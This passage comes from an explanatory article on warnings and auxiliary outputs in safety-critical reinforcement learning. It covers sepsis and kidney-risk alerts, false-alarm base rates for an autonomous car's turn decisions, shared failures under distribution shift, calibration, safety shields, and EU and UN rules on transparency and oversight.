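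### Later work on medical warnings

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaced the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Warnings came 10 hours earlier on average, and detection increased by 20 per cent. Some of this gain may just reflect greater caution. Each stay counts as −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so in theory a 5 per cent risk of death gives an average of −0.5 over the worst tenth. Multiplying every small risk by ten in this way has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, which could also produce more false alarms.

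*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the idea to drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its agent predicts the risks of eight outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and warns doctors when a patient's condition passes a safety threshold. Separate risks are more useful to a doctor than a single flag, because a drug that endangers the kidneys may still be the best way to save a patient's life. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.852 for death in intensive care and 0.923 for dialysis. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than one who doesn't, so most alarms can be wrong even when the score is high.

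### Why a good indicator can be a poor alarm

Suppose a car makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1 per cent are dangerous. Its auxiliary output catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the safe ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous decisions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

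Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15 per cent. If one decision in a thousand were dangerous instead of one in a hundred, the share would fall below 2 per cent. At the original danger rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5 to 0.9 per cent for half the alarms to be real. A car that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes, so it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Neighbouring decisions are similar, so the alarms would come in bursts, but a driver would still soon learn to ignore them.

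The sepsis data show the same effect. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients whose first red or yellow flag came at least 24 hours into the record and at least 16 hours before its end. Of these, 77 survived. Flags were rare among survivors at any one step, but survivors outnumbered the patients who died by nine to one, and a stay had up to 18 steps at which a flag could appear. Some of the 77 flags may have been correct, since doctors might have noticed the danger and averted it. The records don't show which flags were false alarms.

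Acting only on warnings that persist can reduce false alarms. Only 0.5 per cent of survivors had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with about a third of the patients who died. But eight hours is a long time to wait in intensive care, and even a one-second delay may be too long for a vehicle at a junction.

How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what an alarm triggers. If it makes the car wait a moment longer before turning, a false alarm does little harm. If it asks a passenger to take over or makes the car brake hard in traffic, a false alarm can itself cause an accident. People may also rely too much on a display that seldom warns them, which is risky because the output in the table misses 10 of the 100 dangerous decisions.

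### When the policy and its explanation fail together

These calculations assume that the error rates measured in testing still hold in use, which may not be true under distribution shift. The action and the auxiliary output often come from the same encoder and memory state, so the same error can affect both. If the car meets an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a tractor pulling a wide trailer, the encoder may represent it as an ordinary car that is slowing down. The policy then chooses to go, and the display shows that the driver will yield. The explanation may be faithful to the policy, but the prediction and the action are both wrong, and their agreement makes the decision look well founded.

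Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. If the auxiliary output fails independently of the policy and misses 10 per cent of these mistakes, 0.1 per cent of scenes contain a mistake without a warning. If one fault in the encoder causes both the mistake and the missed warning, the figure approaches 1 per cent. The earlier tests with more aggressive drivers used only familiar driver types, so they don't measure this risk.

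Q-values can be especially misleading when an agent learns only from past records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that such an agent can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. The errors then spread through its other estimates, until it confidently chooses actions it has little data on. A display of expected outcomes would show high values for these actions because the data are missing. Rhee found that the stroke policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as estimates from a separate evaluation method.

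Even ordinary data preparation can introduce a shift. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that grouping patient data into fixed time intervals, as Fatemi and colleagues did, made learned policies perform significantly worse when run live in a diabetes simulator. Standard evaluation on past data could fail to detect the decline. Moving a system to another department introduces a larger shift. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an assessment that found a sepsis policy from intensive care to be of limited use in emergency departments, because diagnoses come later there and treatment varies widely.

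### Calibration and independent checks

An output is calibrated if events that it gives a 90 per cent chance happen 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can measure this by grouping past predictions by their stated probability and checking how often the predicted event happened in each group. If drivers given a 97 per cent chance of yielding did so only 85 per cent of the time, the display should show 85 per cent. The left-turning car should then wait, because it should turn only when the chance is at least about 96 per cent.

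Calibration also depends on where the car drives. Suppose a report of a 97 per cent chance that a driver will yield is correct in a town where half of all drivers yield. The odds are then about 32 to 1. In a town where only 18 per cent yield but each type of driver behaves as before, multiplying those odds by 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, gives about 7 to 1, a chance of 88 per cent. Engineers can make this correction if they know the new share of yielding drivers, but not for a kind of driver absent from the training data. Calibration alone is also a weak requirement, since an output that always reported the town's average would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish drivers who yield from those who don't.

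The other remedy is a check that fails for different reasons from the policy. For example, a shield replaces any proposed action that is outside a set of safe actions. For the left-turning car, a shield could block any turn when a radar measures a gap of less than four seconds. The shield doesn't use the policy's reported reasons, so it works even if they are unfaithful. But someone has to define which actions are safe, and a shield that uses the policy's own estimate of the gap would repeat its errors. Similarly, the two sepsis networks are only a partial check on each other because they learned from the same records and use the same memory state.

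A check can also warn that a situation is unfamiliar. Killian and colleagues used a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data, which counteracts overestimation. However, *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) points out that a treatment is not unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it. Similarly, a car that treated every unusual scene as dangerous would raise false alarms.

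### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets transparency and human oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, but amendments in 2026 postponed them. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly provided more time.

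Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Neither article requires a reason for every decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The right applies to most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It would not normally cover a sepsis warning sold as a medical device, which would count as a regulated product. The Act leaves cars mostly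 to separate EU rules on vehicle approval. Even where Article 86 applies, the organisation must provide the explanation, and nothing requires the network to produce an auxiliary output.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation No. 185 also specifies what data a car must record. For the parallel Global Technical Regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after the cars are in use. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to explain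 individual manoeuvres. Manufacturers may still choose to log auxiliary outputs, which investigators could then use alongside the required data.
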